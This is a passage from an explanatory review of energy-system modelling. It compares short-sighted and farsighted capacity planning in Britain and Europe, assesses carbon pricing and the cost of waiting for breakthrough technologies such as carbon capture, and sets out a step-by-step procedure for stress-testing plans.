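Fuso Nerini and colleagues ran the test on the whole British energy system, including transport and heating, from 2010 to 2050. Every planner had to keep within the five-year carbon budgets in British law and then cut emissions steadily to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050, the legal target at the time. One planner had perfect foresight. Another looked 20 years ahead and revised the plan every ten years, and a third looked 10 years ahead and revised it every five.

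All three plans met the target. In 2010 prices, the 20-year plan cost about £104 billion more than the farsighted one over the period, and the 10-year plan about £504 billion more. The 20-year plan was cheaper than the farsighted one until around 2040, so a government that chose it could have pointed to apparent savings for decades. The last five years accounted for £73 billion of its extra cost.

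The farsighted planner invested early in the infrastructure for electric and hydrogen vehicles. The short-sighted planners waited because they could meet the next few carbon budgets without it, and later they could not expand it fast enough. They had to make up for the extra transport emissions elsewhere, largely through cleaner electricity. In 2050, each kilowatt-hour caused 114 grams of carbon dioxide under perfect foresight, 36 grams with the 20-year window and 9 grams with the 10-year window. The 10-year planner also needed over 80 gigawatts more renewable capacity than the farsighted one. Short-sighted decisions in one sector can therefore add large costs in another, and a power planner who models only electricity will miss this effect.

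Fuso Nerini and colleagues then repeated the runs with low-carbon technologies spreading at double and at half the normal maximum speed. The table gives the extra cost compared with perfect foresight at normal speed.

| Speed of adoption | Perfect foresight | 20-year window | 10-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | None | About the same cost | About £250 billion |
| Normal | Benchmark | £104 billion | £504 billion |
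| Half | A little over £150 billion | About £400 billion | Misses the target |

At half speed, the 10-year planner could cut emissions by only about 70%, yet it spent about £250 billion more than the farsighted planner spent on an 80% cut at normal speed.

Slow adoption and short sight make each other worse. Slow adoption alone cost a little over £150 billion, and the 20-year window alone cost £104 billion. The 20-year planner at half speed paid about £400 billion extra, compared with the roughly £260 billion expected from adding the two effects.

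These sums depend heavily on assumptions about how fast technologies can spread, and researchers disagree about that. Fuso Nerini and colleagues cite some studies that find the usual model limits too optimistic compared with history, and others that find them too cautious. They also chose the window lengths arbitrarily. The pattern in the table is therefore more reliable than any single number.

### Europe: idle gas plants and a broken carbon budget

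*European electricity sector decarbonization under different levels of foresight* (Gerbaulet, von Hirschhausen and colleagues, 2019) measures how much equipment short sight leaves idle. In its model of European electricity, the yearly emission limit falls in a straight line to 2% of its starting level by 2050. A planner who knew the limit only five years ahead built 75 gigawatts more gas capacity in 2030 and 2035 than a farsighted planner did. By 2045 the gas plants from 2030 stood unused, though they had replaced some coal and lignite generation before then and so were not a complete waste. The 75 gigawatts was small compared with the whole system, but a similar surplus appeared in every variation that Gerbaulet and colleagues tried.

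In *Understanding the vicious cycle of myopic foresight and constrained technology deployment*, Mannhardt and colleagues (2024) modelled electricity and heating in 28 European countries from 2022 to 2050. They set a carbon budget of 9.9 billion tonnes for the entire period, a population-based share of what the world could emit and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The short-sighted planner saw four years ahead, roughly one electoral cycle, and revised the plan every two years. It could exceed the budget, but at a penalty of €5,000 a tonne, more than any available way of cutting emissions would cost.

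They also varied the build-rate limit. In some runs, the planner could build any amount at once. In others, the limit on new capacity depended on how much of the technology the industry had recently installed, with a growth rate of 13%, the fastest that European onshore wind had achieved. The two kinds of foresight and two building assumptions give four runs.

| | Unlimited building | Limited building |
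|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | Stays within the carbon budget | Stays within the carbon budget |
| Four-year window | Stays within the carbon budget | Exceeds it by 26% |

Neither short sight nor limited building was enough on its own to break the emissions budget. The farsighted planner with limited building started early. The short-sighted planner with unlimited building emitted heavily at first, then built clean plants very fast once the risk of exceeding the budget fell within its planning horizon. The short-sighted planner with limited building passed the limit around 2030, overshot it by 2.6 billion tonnes, and took until the 2040s to stabilise emissions.

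Mannhardt and colleagues report that short-sighted planning with limited building costs €7,495 billion, 23% more than the benchmark's €6,106 billion. But the benchmark assumes both perfect foresight and unlimited building, so the difference reflects the building limits as well as short sight. The benchmark plan adds more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2022 alone, which no real industry could do.

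The run with perfect foresight and limited building would separate the two effects. If the letter *L* marks limited building, then

$$
C_{S,L}-C_{P}=\underbrace{(C_{S,L}-C_{P,L})}_{\text{short sight}}+\underbrace{(C_{P,L}-C_{P})}_{\text{limited building}}
$$

The main article gives no total cost for this run, so a reader cannot divide the 23% between the two brackets. But limits on building can never make a farsighted plan cheaper, so the second bracket is zero or more, and short sight under realistic building limits accounts for at most 23%.

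The 23% evidently excludes the penalty for exceeding the carbon budget, because that penalty would be larger than the €1,389 billion gap between the two runs. At €5,000 a tonne, the overshoot would cost €13,000 billion, or about €3,300 billion even if the planner paid all of it in 2050 and discounted it at 5%. The short-sighted planner therefore spent more on equipment and fuel and also emitted more.

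The short-sighted planner spent much of the money in a late rush to build capacity. By 2050 it had 3,350 gigawatts of renewable capacity, over 60% more than the benchmark, and had to leave much of it unused when demand was low. (The article prints "TW", but 3,350 terawatts would be hundreds of times the world's generating capacity.) As in Britain, the savings came first. The yearly cost of electricity was €16 billion lower than the benchmark in 2024 and €137 billion higher in 2050.

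The model has no construction lead times, because a planner with a four-year window would never start a plant that takes longer than that to build. This makes Europe's task look easier than it is. The four-year window has the opposite effect, because it is short for an investor, as Mannhardt and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it partly because the same window also applies to how the planner runs existing plants, and operators usually look less far ahead than investors do.

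### Are real investors short-sighted?

A paired test shows how much short-sighted planning would cost, but not whether planners are short-sighted. To check that, Mannhardt and colleagues started their model in 2016, just after the Paris climate agreement, and compared its results with what happened up to the end of 2021.

| Emissions from European electricity and heating, 2016–2021 | Billion tonnes of CO₂ |
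|---|---|
| Perfect foresight, unlimited building | 6.8 |
| Observed | 9.5 |
| Four-year window, limited building | 10.5 |

The real figure is much closer to the short-sighted run, and Mannhardt and colleagues conclude that Europe behaved like a short-sighted planner. The evidence does not establish this, because the two runs again differ in building limits as well as foresight. A farsighted planner who could build only gradually would also have emitted more than 6.8 billion tonnes. In addition, nobody in 2016 had to keep to the model's carbon budget. An investor who looked thirty years ahead and expected governments to miss the 1.5°C goal would have had little reason to follow the farsighted path.

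Sitarz and colleagues, at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, looked for evidence in prices instead. Under the EU's emissions trading system, power companies and heavy industry need an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the number of new allowances falls over time. Companies can save unused allowances, so if they expect a shortage in fifteen years, they should start saving now, which raises today's price. If they look only ten years ahead, they won't notice the shortage, so the price stays low.

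The allowance price was below €10 a tonne for years, rose to between €20 and €30 in 2019 and 2020, and reached €70 to €90 in 2021 and 2022. Sitarz and colleagues modelled the price under the rules in force at each stage, first with farsighted companies and then with companies that looked only ten years ahead. The real price was closer to the short-sighted result before 2018 and closer to the farsighted result from 2018 onwards. Tighter limits alone could not explain the increase if companies had remained short-sighted. Speculation could not explain it either, because outside investors who bought 5% of the auctioned allowances in the model raised the price in 2025 by less than €10.

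Sitarz and colleagues suggest that reforms of the trading system convinced companies that the EU was serious and led them to plan further ahead. This is a plausible reading of the prices, but the researchers did not measure what companies believed. Gas prices also rose sharply in 2022, which made coal more attractive and increased demand for allowances. This could be part of the reason the allowance price approached the farsighted calculation.

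Both studies could be right about the years from 2018 to 2021, although they seem to disagree. A carbon price can respond within days when expectations change, but emissions respond slowly because they come mostly from power stations and boilers that people chose years earlier. Mannhardt and colleagues also note that by 2023 the market price had risen into the range of their farsighted run with limited building, although the market and their model cover slightly different sectors.

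Investors probably vary a good deal in how far they look ahead. Sitarz and colleagues cite estimates of 3 to 12 years for manufacturing companies, and two studies in which a foresight window of about ten years best reproduced the carbon market before the later price rises. The electricity investors Groenewoud interviewed bought forecasts for 10 to 15 years. The British 10-year results are therefore a better guide to private investors than the European four-year results, which may be a better guide to governments.

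If the Potsdam explanation is correct, investors can also become short-sighted again. Sitarz and colleagues modelled a hypothetical crisis that destroyed confidence in the trading system in 2025. The carbon price fell below €30, and yearly investment in onshore wind over the next decade dropped to a third of the level with farsighted investors.

### Why a carbon price can fall short

A government could try to make up for short sight by charging for carbon, so that a distant climate target affects investors' costs today. A natural choice for the charge is the emission limit's shadow price in a perfect-foresight model run. This is the amount by which total cost would fall if the limit allowed one more tonne. If farsighted investors had to pay this price every year, they would build the same system even without the emission limit.

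Short-sighted planners cut emissions less than farsighted ones at the same carbon price. Fuso Nerini and colleagues replaced the short-sighted planners' carbon budgets with the carbon price from their farsighted run, which rose from £37 a tonne in 2020 to £288 in 2050. Emissions in 2050 were about 70% below their 1990 level with the 20-year window and 67% below with the 10-year window, short of the 80% target. The 10-year planner would have needed a price of over £1,000 a tonne in 2050 to reach 80%.

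Mannhardt and colleagues tested two price paths on their four-year planner with limited building. Both paths came from farsighted runs, so they differ only because of the building limits.

| Source of the price | Price in 2022 | Price in 2050 | Overshoot of the carbon budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsighted run, unlimited building | €43 | €168 | 29% to 83% |
| Farsighted run, limited building | €107 | €418 | Under 10% |

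The lower price failed because it was based on the assumption that industry could expand at any speed. The size of the overshoot depended on how fast industry could actually expand. The delays also varied by sector. Electricity, where renewables were already well established, reached the EU's 2030 goal at most two years later than under the higher price. Renewable heating reached its goal four years later, and carbon storage, which hardly exists yet, lagged by up to 13 years. A low price pays for technologies that are almost competitive, but those starting from nothing need the most time to grow.

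The higher price nearly kept Europe within its budget, even though the planner saw only four years ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the British result, because the British price also came from a run with limits on adoption, yet it fell well short. The shapes of the price paths may partly explain the difference. The British price rises almost eightfold in thirty years, so most of the incentive arrives late. The European price rises fourfold and starts at €107, which may be high enough for clean plants to pay for themselves within the first window. If so, a government that wants to influence short-sighted investors should give the current price more attention than the price in 2050.

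Such a price is politically difficult, and investors may doubt that it will last. Sitarz and colleagues recommend considering a price floor, or minimum carbon price, which would limit the damage if investors' confidence collapsed. The floor would not help much if the government set it using a model in which industry can build without limit.

### Longer windows, faster building and interim targets

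The most direct way to reduce short sight is to plan over a longer window. Mannhardt and colleagues found that ten years was enough to keep Europe within its carbon budget across a wide range of building speeds. Ten years is not a safe rule, though. In the British case, a 10-year window met the target at normal building speed only with an extra £504 billion of spending, and at half speed the target could not be met at all.

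Faster building reduces the need to look ahead. If every technology could grow as fast as solar power once did in Europe, at 29%, a four-year window would be enough to stay within the European budget. In Britain, doubling the speed of adoption halved the extra cost of the 10-year window and nearly eliminated it for the 20-year window. Faster building may be more realistic for many governments than persuading investors to care about 2050, because a minister can shorten a permit procedure within one term, while persuading investors depends on what later ministers do.

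If they are strict enough, binding interim targets stop a short-sighted planner from using up a long-term budget too early. The European model included a 2030 limit of 1.06 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the budget of 9.9 billion tonnes would last just over nine years, so a planner could meet the 2030 limit and still be on course to exceed the budget.

Planners can also meet interim targets in an expensive way. The extra £504 billion in Britain and the 75 gigawatts of surplus gas plants in Europe both arose even though the planners met binding limits. It helps if investors know the limits for the next fifteen or twenty years, not just the next limit.

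Fixed yearly emissions limits take away some useful freedom, but the loss seems small. Gerbaulet and colleagues compared them with a single budget of about 22.5 billion tonnes that a farsighted planner could spread over the years from 2015 to 2050. The planner cut emissions faster before 2030, mainly by running existing gas plants in place of coal, and kept more of the budget for the 2040s. Total cost fell by about 1%, or €1.2 billion a year. That saving is small enough to give up if yearly limits really do prevent a short-sighted government from exceeding its emissions budget.

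### The case for looking less far ahead

All these comparisons favour the farsighted planner because its forecast is always correct. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues point out that studies of foresight have shown that short-sighted models can lock in the wrong equipment, while farsighted models can depend on technologies that may never arrive.

Fuso Nerini and colleagues raise this objection to their own results, writing that a short-sighted plan may fail to prepare for the future but avoids "putting all the eggs in one uncertain basket". The 20-year planner in Britain spent no more than the farsighted one until about 2040, and £104 billion may be a fair price for keeping options open if policy, technology or demand could change greatly by then. They do not extend this defence to the 10-year window or to slow adoption, where the extra cost is much larger and the target may be impossible to meet.

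A wrong forecast can be expensive. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (2026) took seven perfect-foresight plans, each the cheapest for one set of future energy prices, and tested every plan under all seven sets. In its worst case, each plan cost between 6.1% and 30.9% more than the cheapest plan for those prices. Each was locked into either natural gas or hydrogen. These losses are larger than the 1.0% to 2.5% that short sight cost in the European power-market models, and the largest exceeds the 23% ceiling from Mannhardt and colleagues. However, the test did not include a short-sighted planner, so it does not show that one would have done better.

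A short-sighted planner still bets on the future. In the study by Poncelet and colleagues, the investment in Belgian coal plants depended on profits holding up after the window closed, and they did not. A farsighted planner at least has to write the forecast down, where other people can challenge it.

The choice then depends on how likely the forecast is to be right and how much each mistake would cost. In the earlier example of the gas and hydro plants, building gas loses 0.6 billion if the carbon charge arrives, and building hydro loses 0.9 billion if a new government repeals it. If *p* is the chance that the charge survives, the expected losses are equal when

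$$
0.6\,p = 0.9\,(1-p), \qquad p = 0.6
$$

Hydro is the better choice only if the planner thinks the charge has more than a 60% chance of surviving.

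## Testing a plan that waits for a better technology

Planners also have to weigh the odds when they delay building because a better technology may be coming. A planner who expects cheap, clean power stations in 2035 has a reason to build little before then, but will have lost years if they never become available.

In 2018, Heuberger and colleagues tested this strategy on Great Britain's power system. The strategy was close to official policy at the time. *What is the value of CCS?*, a set of slides by Patrizio, Pratama and Mac Dowell, quotes the energy minister Claire Perry, who called carbon capture "a pre-commercial technology" and wanted the option of using it at scale in the 2030s if its cost came down. The slides also list projects at Peterhead, Kingsnorth, Longannet and White Rose that were proposed and dropped between 2005 and 2015.

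### A technology that arrives unannounced

The model covers 2015 to 2050 in five-year steps. A single planner owns the whole system and chooses among power stations, storage and cables to neighbouring countries. The model assumes no limits on transmission inside Great Britain. It uses 11 representative days for each year. Using these days instead of all 8,760 hours changed total cost by no more than 2.5%, but the days are not linked, so the model cannot represent storing summer energy for the winter. Demand grows by 1% a year, or 41% over the whole period, and each run has one fixed set of prices.

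A maturity parameter *M* makes a technology available or unavailable by scaling its build-rate limit:

$$
x_{i,a}\ \le\ B_i\,M_{i,a}\,\Delta a
$$

Here *x* is still new capacity, *B* is now a yearly limit, and Δ*a* is the length of the period, five years. For the unicorn technology, *M* is zero until 2035 and one from then on. The farsighted planner knows this from the start, while the short-sighted planner, who plans one period at a time, learns of the new option in 2035.

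The unicorn in the main runs is a gas plant with chemical looping, a way of burning fuel that leaves nearly pure carbon dioxide, ready for storage. It emits nothing and costs £1,066 per kilowatt. The first 500-megawatt unit costs twice as much because the cost of early plants includes pipelines and storage sites. The cost reaches its lowest level with the ninth unit. Industry can add 1 gigawatt a year.

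A short-sighted planner who doesn't know about this plant has no reason to wait for it, so Heuberger and colleagues modelled the wait through the limits they set on all other technologies.

| Most capacity industry can add, GW a year | Act now | Wait, and it arrives | Wait, and it never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture on gas, coal and biomass plants | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead-acid batteries | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
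| Nuclear | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Onshore and offshore wind | 3.1 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Efficient gas plants without capture | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.9 |
| Chemical-looping gas | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The study also varies whether the planner is short-sighted or has perfect foresight, and whether it must meet a falling emission limit or pay a carbon price. In the supplement, the planner acts now in scenarios 1a (short-sighted) and 1b (perfect foresight), waits successfully in those numbered 2, and waits unsuccessfully in those numbered 3. For the cost comparison, Heuberger and colleagues also ran the strategy of acting now with the new technology available.

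### The cost of waiting

Setting the cost of acting now without any breakthrough at 100, the results are:

| Strategy | New technology | Cumulative cost to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Never arrives | 100 |
| Act now | Arrives in 2035, as the planner foresaw | 87 |
| Wait | Arrives in 2035 | More than acting now |
| Wait | Never arrives | 161 |

If an emission limit is enforced, a planner who waits for a better technology ends up with an oversized system that is idle much of the time. Heuberger and colleagues report that with only a carbon price, the system is still far from clean in 2050, even if the awaited technology appears.

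The better technology becomes available too late to replace what the planner has already built. Britain could add at most 1 gigawatt of it a year, for a maximum of 10 gigawatts by 2040, and both the waiting and the acting planner built that much. By 2050 the acting planner had 19.5 gigawatts and the waiting planner only 15, probably because the gas plants built in the meantime left less room for it.

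Imperial College London's press release misstated the 61% figure, claiming that using existing technologies now could save 61% of future costs. A few paragraphs later, it correctly said that waiting in vain would increase costs by 61%. If acting now costs 100 and waiting costs 161, acting now saves 61 out of 161, or about 38%. For the saving to be 61%, waiting would have to cost more than two and a half times as much as acting now.

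The study does not give a probability that the technology will arrive, but planners don't need one if waiting costs more whether or not it arrives.

Someone who doubts the result for a successful wait can still work out how good the odds would have to be. If the technology arrives, even a planner who knew about it all along pays 87, so a waiting planner can hardly pay less. A planner who acts now and ignores the technology when it comes pays 100. Waiting can therefore gain at most about 13, and it loses 61 if the technology never comes. If *G* is the gain, *L* the loss and *p* the chance of arrival, waiting breaks even on average when

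$$
pG=(1-p)L,\qquad p=\frac{L}{L+G}=\frac{61}{74}\approx 0.82
$$

For a planner in 2018, an 82% chance that the technology will arrive by 2035 is equivalent to a chance of about 10% each year. The calculation is only as reliable as the 61 and the 13, and both depend heavily on what the model allows.

### Reactors, batteries, fuel prices and demand

Heuberger and colleagues repeated the test with other candidate technologies. Small modular reactors, factory-built nuclear units of 50 megawatts each, started at £3,567 per kilowatt, and the price either stayed constant or fell 10% each time capacity doubled. They also let industry build up to 1 gigawatt of batteries a year and 30 gigawatts in total, compared with a limit of 3 gigawatts by 2050 in the main acting runs.

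| Capacity in GW | Waiting, 2040 | Waiting, 2050 | Acting, 2040 | Acting, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-looping gas | 10 | 15 | 10 | 19.5 |
| Small reactors, constant price | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Small reactors, falling price | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Batteries, looser limits | 6.3 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 2.9 |

The waiting planner never built a small reactor. Heuberger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the price, but the acting planner faced the same price and built several gigawatts. The plants each planner already owned and the acting planner's perfect foresight must also have mattered. Twenty years of building other kinds of plants can leave a power system with no use for a breakthrough that would otherwise have been worth having.

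The battery figures for 2050 are hard to interpret because old batteries retire, cables to other countries take over some of their role, and nothing in the model favours buying replacements that would earn most of their money after 2050. Heuberger and colleagues acknowledge this end effect but do not correct for it. Extra batteries cut the system's annual cost significantly in 2030. In later years, the system with more wind, solar and batteries cost up to 150% more a year than the one with chemical looping, but nobody has built a chemical looping plant at scale.

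High fuel prices changed little. In one waiting scenario, the planner built 25.5 gigawatts of efficient gas plants instead of 26.25.

Demand mattered much more. In the main runs, demand grew 41% by 2050, although the government's climate advisers expected growth of between 50% and 135%. When Heuberger and colleagues raised growth to 95%, the farsighted planner had to build every low-carbon technology at its maximum rate in every period. A short-sighted planner that also acted from the start paid 9% more in total, partly because it bought gas plants, pumped hydro and batteries too early. Unmet demand reached 0.046%, close to the permitted maximum, in 2035, five years sooner than under perfect foresight.

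That 9% is due to short sight alone, because both planners had the same technologies and build-rate limits. It is several times the 1.0% to 2.5% found in the European power-market models, which had no emission limit.

*Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems* (2026) found, by contrast, that demand had little effect on the best system compared with construction and fuel costs. The two results are compatible if demand varied less in the later study, or if its build-rate limits were looser. A planner who already expects to build at the maximum rate has more reason to worry about demand than one who could build faster.

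### Is it delay that costs 61%?

The waiting planner is not allowed to build any batteries or power stations with carbon capture for 35 years, even after it becomes obvious that the better technology won't arrive. In the acting runs, the limits allow up to about 30 gigawatts of carbon-capture plants by 2050. The waiting planner can instead build about 12 gigawatts more wind.

A real government that gave up on a breakthrough in 2035 would turn to whatever was available then. The 61% therefore reflects both waiting and a permanent ban on the main alternatives. It probably also reflects some ordinary short-sightedness, since the slides by Patrizio and colleagues compare a short-sighted planner who waits with a farsighted one who acts.

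*Go Now or Wait and See?* (2017) gives a rough idea of how much the ban matters. It used a closely related model of the British system, also with a clean, flexible and cheap technology that arrives in 2035. Leaving out gas and coal plants with carbon capture raised total cost by 44%. Subtracting this from the 61% loss would leave a loss of 17%, and waiting would then break even at a 57% chance of success instead of 82%. This subtraction is crude because the two studies differ in other ways.

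The gain from a breakthrough is just as uncertain. In the 2017 test, the unicorn reduced total cost by only 2%, which is within the error from compressing the year into a few days. It replaced some of the carbon-capture plants but did not change the best time to start building the rest. With a gain of 2% and a loss of 17%, waiting would be justified only if the chance of a breakthrough were almost 90%.

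Later work from Imperial College suggests a large gain is unlikely, at least for better carbon capture. Pratama and Mac Dowell (2019), in *Technology Value and Techno-Economic Criteria of Unicorn Technology*, asked how good a new capture plant must be for the model to select it over the existing kind. It had to cost less than £1,500 per kilowatt and turn about 64% of the fuel's energy into electricity, roughly the theoretical maximum for one of the most promising designs. A plant with 55% efficiency was worth building only if it cost no more than a gas plant without capture. None of the next-generation designs they examined was good enough to be selected.

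In *Carbon capture and storage investment*, Pratama and Mac Dowell (2022) found that better capture technology would increase its developers' market share but barely reduce total system cost. They recommend that governments fund pipelines and storage sites and leave capture technology to private companies. This is a good argument against waiting for better capture equipment, but it doesn't apply to a breakthrough in batteries or solar power, which would be useful in a different way.

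The study's choice of technologies favours carbon capture on both sides of the comparison. Carbon capture is the main technology that only the acting planner may build, and the unicorn is another form of it. Part of the funding came from IEAGHG, an international research programme on carbon capture. The results may still be right, but this is a reason to look at independent tests and at systems that rely on other technologies. IEAGHG's own *Power CCS* (2024) later found that, in Britain in 2035, a system with a large share of wind and solar would generate electricity at a similar or slightly lower cost than one made up only of low-carbon plants that can run on demand.

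### How the technologies have fared

Eight years on, some of the 2018 assumptions look too cautious and others too hopeful.

The battery assumptions are now the most outdated. Heuberger and colleagues chose lead-acid batteries because they had good data on them, and noted that lithium-ion batteries were likely to enter the market. Lithium-ion soon dominated the market, and by 2024 Britain had more battery capacity than the 3 gigawatts that the main runs allowed for 2050. A cap that low makes wind and solar look harder to manage than they are, and makes plants that can run at any time look more valuable.

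Solar power has become much cheaper too. According to Woodwell Climate (2026), by 2025 a solar plant for daytime power cost less to build than a fossil or nuclear one in most places. Batteries were still too expensive to cover much more than the evening peak, but if prices kept falling as they had, solar power with batteries would become the cheapest source of electricity within a decade. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) recommends that modellers update their assumptions to reflect a high probability of cheap renewables.

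Carbon capture, by contrast, has fallen short of the 2018 study's assumption that it was an existing technology the planner could start using. Pratama and Mac Dowell report that by 2022 numerous attempts to deploy it had failed and people still saw it as pre-commercial. The British government has since committed £21.7 billion to it, about three quarters of which will come from levies on energy bills, according to Green Alliance's *Is the government wasting money on CCS* (2025). By August 2025, no cement plant had received approval or a final investment decision for carbon capture, although cement is one of the uses with the best case for it.

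Small reactors are also still a hope. In the April 2026 version of their Belgian study, Coppitters and colleagues use the failure of small reactors to break through as an example of an unexpected event. They define "unicorns" as technologies between levels 3 (proof of concept) and 7 (full demonstration) on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, and their list includes small reactors and advanced forms of carbon capture.

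A planner who followed the study's advice in 2018 would therefore have relied partly on a technology that did not arrive on time. The 44% from the 2017 test is an estimate of what that could cost. If a technology is listed as "available" but nobody has built it at scale, it needs the same test as a unicorn technology.

The demand assumption may also prove too low. British plans include more than 6 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and around 11 by 2035, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Why Britain needs an energy strategy reset*. The 2018 study did not consider data centres, which would add to the demand from electric cars and heating.

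The case for waiting is still weak, because energy technologies typically take three to four decades to get from early research to wide commercial use, according to a review cited by UKERC, the UK Energy Research Centre. An idea in early research in 2018 would therefore be ready around 2050. Even an instant breakthrough would take time to spread. In a simulation described in MIT's *What if the Perfect Climate Fix Can't Arrive in Time?* (2021), a surprise source of carbon-free energy avoided only 7.5% of projected emissions by 2050.

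The surprises that did help came from products that people were already buying. This points to a reason for acting early that the 61% does not include. A technology's cost tends to fall by a constant percentage each time the world's installed capacity doubles, so building some now makes later units cheaper. Heuberger, Staffell and colleagues (2017) added this effect to their British model in *The changing costs of technology and the optimal investment timing*. The best date for new offshore wind farms became five years earlier, moving to 2025, the amount worth building rose by up to 75%, and total investment fell by 7%.

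But most of that learning happens worldwide. A single country can let others pay for the expensive early units and buy the cheaper ones later, as many have done with solar panels. Planners should distinguish between waiting a few years for the price of an existing product to fall steadily and waiting for an invention, which is much riskier.

### Running the test on another plan

A planner can run the same kind of test with any capacity expansion model that has a rolling horizon. The procedure below avoids the main weaknesses of the 2018 test.

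1. List every technology on which the plan relies but which nobody has yet built at the required scale and price. Include those that the plan describes as available.

2. Write down what waiting means in the next one or two periods. It might mean no new nuclear plants before 2035, or half as much offshore wind. Restrict only those decisions. From the date when the planner would give up hope, the waiting strategy should have access to everything that the acting strategy has.

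3. Set at least three outcomes for each technology: it arrives on time, one period late, or never. *The role of Projects of Common Interest* (2025) did this for planned European hydrogen and carbon dioxide pipelines. A fourth outcome, in which the technology arrives on time at twice the expected price, is often more realistic than complete failure.

4. Keep the outcome hidden. Each strategy should fix its early decisions before the model changes the maturity parameter. Give both strategies the same planning window, and add a perfect-foresight run for each outcome as a benchmark.

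5. Use the same demand, build-rate limits and targets throughout. The pipeline study shows how much a change of targets can matter. When its modellers removed every long-term target except the one for emissions, the system cost €4.3 to €4.6 billion a year less in 2030, because it no longer had to meet a minimum for hydrogen production. A planner who changed the targets and the technology together could mistake such a saving for an effect of the technology.

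6. Record emissions, unmet demand and idle capacity next to total cost, and list any penalty payments separately, so that nobody mistakes a high penalty set by the modeller for the cost of equipment.

7. Compare the strategies under each outcome. If one is cheaper in every case, the planner can choose it without estimating any probabilities. If not, calculate the break-even chance from the gain and the loss, and ask people who know the technology whether the real chance is higher. They should be free to give a different chance for each date. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), for example, treats a fusion breakthrough as a random event that can happen in any year.

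8. Lower the price of the new technology step by step until the model starts to build it. *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems* estimates such thresholds with a margin of uncertainty, by varying the other costs at the same time. If the threshold is below anything its developers promise, there is no point in waiting.

9. Repeat the test with higher demand and slower building, since both reduce the chance of catching up after a failed wait.

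If computing power limits the number of runs, it is usually better to shorten the planning window a little than to reduce each year to a few days. *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison* (2024) found that perfect foresight made plans slightly cheaper when the model used 20 sample weeks a year, but generally no better than short-sighted plans that used all 52 weeks. Detail within each year matters especially if the candidate is a battery, because its value depends on the order of windy and calm hours.

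The planner should also test strategies between the two extremes. *Benders Decomposition with Partial Non-Anticipativity Relaxation* (2026) planned the electricity and heat supply of a Turkish university campus under uncertainty about how fast solar panels and batteries would improve. The first investments were the same in every scenario, and later ones depended on how the technologies had improved. If solar panels improved quickly and batteries did not, the plan included 156 megawatts of solar power by the second stage, compared with 108 if both improved slowly. Where progress was slow, the plan included more wind turbines, built earlier.

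## Finding the combinations of events that break a plan

Testing a plan against the failure of one technology leaves out the other things that can go wrong in the same decade. *European Electricity Prices in Times of Multiple Crises* (Mier, 2023) describes three parts of Europe's recent energy crisis: soaring prices for gas, coal and electricity, poor availability of French nuclear plants, and low hydropower output. These problems made one another worse because power companies had to replace some of the missing nuclear and hydropower by burning fuel that had just become expensive. A plan can pass a separate test for each of these events and still fail when all three happen at once.

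### What a few hand-written scenarios leave out

Planners have usually dealt with surprises by writing a few stories about the future, turning each into numbers and running a model on them. These stories tend to stay close to what the planners already expect. According to *Economic Disruptions in Long Term Energy Scenarios* (2019), even comprehensive studies by international agencies tend to assume steady trends in economic growth, energy prices and efficiency. Until 2003, most energy studies assumed oil would cost $20 to $30 a barrel for the next two decades, as Krey, Martinsen and Wagner recall in *Stochastic Energy Import Prices in a Multi-Regional Energy Systems Model*. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, later noted that the published scenarios had not covered the prices that followed.

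Martinsen, Krey and Markewitz (2007), in *Implications of high energy prices for energy system and emissions*, used a model that plans one period after another to test how such prices would affect Germany. They compared a steady price rise and a sudden price shock with a scenario of moderate prices. Both reduced energy use, shifted supply from oil and gas towards renewables, and cut carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2030 by between 4.1% and 6.4%. With steadily rising prices, the reductions kept growing. After the shock, energy use and emissions reached a low around 2015 and then moved back towards the moderate-price scenario. A planner who tests only one kind of price rise could therefore misjudge how long the effects of high prices last.

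*A multi-model assessment of technological constraints on Europe's energy transition* (Fragkos, Zisarou and colleagues, 2026) uses three models of the EU's energy system to test three shocks involving shortages of technology and materials. In the first, trade barriers force each region to make its own solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which raises their cost. The other two cap the use of biomass and of carbon capture. Climate policies, including carbon prices, stay the same throughout, so the main effect of the shocks is higher emissions.

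| Shock | Extra CO₂ in 2040, million tonnes a year | Extra CO₂ by 2050, million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Costlier renewables and batteries | 40 to 190 in the two short-sighted models | 90 to 180 |
| Limited biomass | 260 to 640 in the two short-sighted models; 103 less with perfect foresight | 450 and 1,130 in the two short-sighted models |
| Limited carbon capture | 100 to 470 | 305 to 1,100 |

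When biomass was scarce, the perfect-foresight model reduced emissions in 2040 because it accounted for the shortage in advance and built the alternatives early. The models differ in other ways too, so foresight may not explain the whole gap. But a planner who tests shocks only with perfect foresight can easily conclude that a shortage does no harm.

Fragkos and colleagues tested each shock separately. Adding those results would not give the effect of two shocks together, which can only be found by running the models with both. Power stations that burn biomass and capture the carbon dioxide need both resources, and when the models limited carbon capture alone, biomass use in 2050 also fell by 6 to 7 exajoules. A joint shock to biomass and carbon capture could therefore do less damage than the sum of the two separate shocks, or more if each resource was the main substitute for the other.

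The number of joint runs grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events that each either happen or don't can form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all, which is too many to write a story for each.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a way to search these combinations without first assigning them probabilities. It originated at RAND, an American research institute, in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move to market economies, while their colleague Steve Bankes was studying how imperfect computer models could inform policy. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set out the method in their book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, where they ask which actions today will serve long-term interests rather than what the future will bring.

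The method starts with a plan and looks for ways to break it:

1. Fix one or more candidate plans, and decide what counts as failure.
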